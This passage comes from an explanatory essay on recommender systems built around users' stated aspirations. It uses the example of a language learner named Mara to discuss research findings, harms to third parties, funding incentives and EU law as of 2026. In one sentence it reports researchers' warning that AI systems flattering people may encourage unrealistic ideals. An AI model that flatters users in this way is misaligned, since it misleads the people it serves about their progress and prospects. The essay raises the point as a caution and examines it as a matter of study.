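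These experiments mostly measured reactions soon after people saw a few posts, so they don't show what months of exposure would do. But in some experiments, women felt better about their own bodies after seeing idealised ones, perhaps because they imagined reaching the ideal.

Studies of overall social media use find smaller effects or none. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, people who left Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election reported moods only 0.04 standard deviations better than those of people who left for one week. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of experiments found no significant average effect of social media use on mental health, though other researchers dispute how he combined the studies. These studies tested social media as a whole, which includes jokes and messages from friends as well as images of ideal lives. A feed devoted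 to someone's ideal could have a stronger effect than an ordinary one.

However, support for an ideal can be good for people. Kumashiro and colleagues review studies of couples in which people whose partners treated them in line with their ideal selves had higher well-being, even if they made little progress towards those ideals. Whether products can do the same is uncertain, since only three preliminary studies have tested it directly. In one, Facebook users in Thailand who felt the site supported their ideal selves reported higher self-esteem, and moderate users reported the greatest benefits. The study was correlational, so people with high self-esteem may simply have seen Facebook more favourably.

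This suggests that Mara's feed should more often show her the next thing she can do than the life she doesn't have. It could compare her with her own past, for instance by replaying a conversation she couldn't follow in March. She should also be able to pause the goal without losing it. But progress reports are reminders too, and they can hurt when there is no progress. Kumashiro and colleagues warn that AI systems that flatter people may encourage unrealistic ideals, so praise isn't a safe substitute.

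### Costs to other people

Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions they endorse that are bad for the world. A landlord may sincerely want to raise rents as fast as the law allows, and a feed that showed him how would serve that goal at his tenants' expense. Some goals also conflict. If ten people want the same promotion and all get better career advice, nine will still be disappointed, perhaps after working many more hours.

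A recommender can't calculate how every goal would affect everyone else. It can refuse to serve a short list of plainly harmful goals and leave the rest to the laws that govern landlords and employers. Society treats libraries the same way, but a recommender, unlike a library, regularly sends its users new tactics for reaching their goals.

Feeds that suit each person can also narrow what a whole group sees. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommenders made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. They also cite a study in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but reduced its overall diversity. Chosen role models could have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 learners each follow a different mixture of teachers, and then 600 of them pick the same famous linguist as their standard. Each of the 600 might get a better feed, but teachers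 who don't fit the linguist's taste would lose most of their audience, and a mistake by the linguist would reach all 600 learners.

Political goals can also narrow feeds. When Milli and colleagues based a feed on users' stated preferences, it showed people fewer posts from their political opponents. A platform could reserve a few places for items from outside a user's chosen group, or limit how many feeds one role model can dominate. Users may not have endorsed either measure, so the platform would have to tell them what it had adopted and defend it as a benefit to the public.

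### Who pays for the recommender

Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people watch more, so they lose money when a user's goal is to watch less. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, argues that this problem is mainly economic rather than technological. Griffith once built a simple collaborative-filtering recommender for a job site and reports that it worked well because employers paid for the site and wanted good matches as much as job seekers did. Even there, the free recommendations drew enough people away from the paid search page to cost the company thousands of dollars a day.

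Subscriptions don't remove the conflict. A dating app, Griffith's example, loses a customer whenever it finds someone a lasting partner. A language app that charges Mara by the month would earn more if she learned slowly but stayed hopeful. Subscriptions do reduce the need to sell her attention, and participants in Khambatta's experiment said they would pay slightly more for recommendations based on their ideals. Charging her when she passes a conversation test would bring the app's interests closer to hers, although the app might then turn away slow learners or teach only what the test covers.

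Outside companies could instead offer filters that reorder an existing platform's feed. Forethought expects platforms to resist, because the filters would draw attention away from the content that earns platforms money. Griffith predicts that platforms would make legal threats and change their terms of service. Networks such as Bluesky, which invite outsiders to build feeds, avoid this obstacle. But a filter's maker also needs income and would hold a detailed record of its users' goals, so it could be tempted to sell that record too.

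The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data. The duty would forbid a company from using the data or designing its service against those people's best interests. It would suit aspirations well, because people reveal them expecting help. Mara's app could recommend a paid course that suited her but couldn't favour a worse one for a commission. Courts would still have to decide what her best interests were when what she wanted now conflicted with what she would want later, and a duty to users wouldn't protect other people, such as the landlord's tenants.

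### EU rules in December 2026

No EU law deals with inferred aspirations as such, but several reach them.

| Law | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | People can see what a company has inferred about them and stop its use for direct marketing | The right to take data to another service doesn't cover inferences |
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | No platform has to offer a feed based on the user's own goals |
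| Political advertising regulation | Online political ads can target people with personal data only if they explicitly consent | It doesn't cover most ordinary recommendations |
| AI Act | It bans some manipulative and exploitative AI | The ban requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an aspiration that a company links to an identifiable person is personal data even if the company guessed it. The company needs a legal basis for using it, and the person can ask for corrections. Goals that reveal something sensitive get stronger protection, such as "recover from anorexia", which concerns health, or "become a better Catholic", which concerns religion. Learning Spanish would not normally qualify. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stronger protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

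The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. It bans ads based on profiles that use sensitive data, and all profile-based ads aimed at users the platform knows are minors. An advertiser could still target an adult's wish to learn Spanish or look more fashionable if it complied with data protection law. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being. This duty is the most direct way to act against a feed that serves a user's wish to be dangerously thin. The option of a feed without profiling protects people from inferences about them, but it removes the personalisation that a goal-based feed needs.

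Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Encouraging an addict to take drugs might well break these rules, but persuading Mara to swap fluency for songs almost certainly wouldn't, because a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. The Act doesn't list ordinary feed recommenders among its high-risk systems, which face stricter requirements.

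The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Users won't be able to rely on the Act until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.
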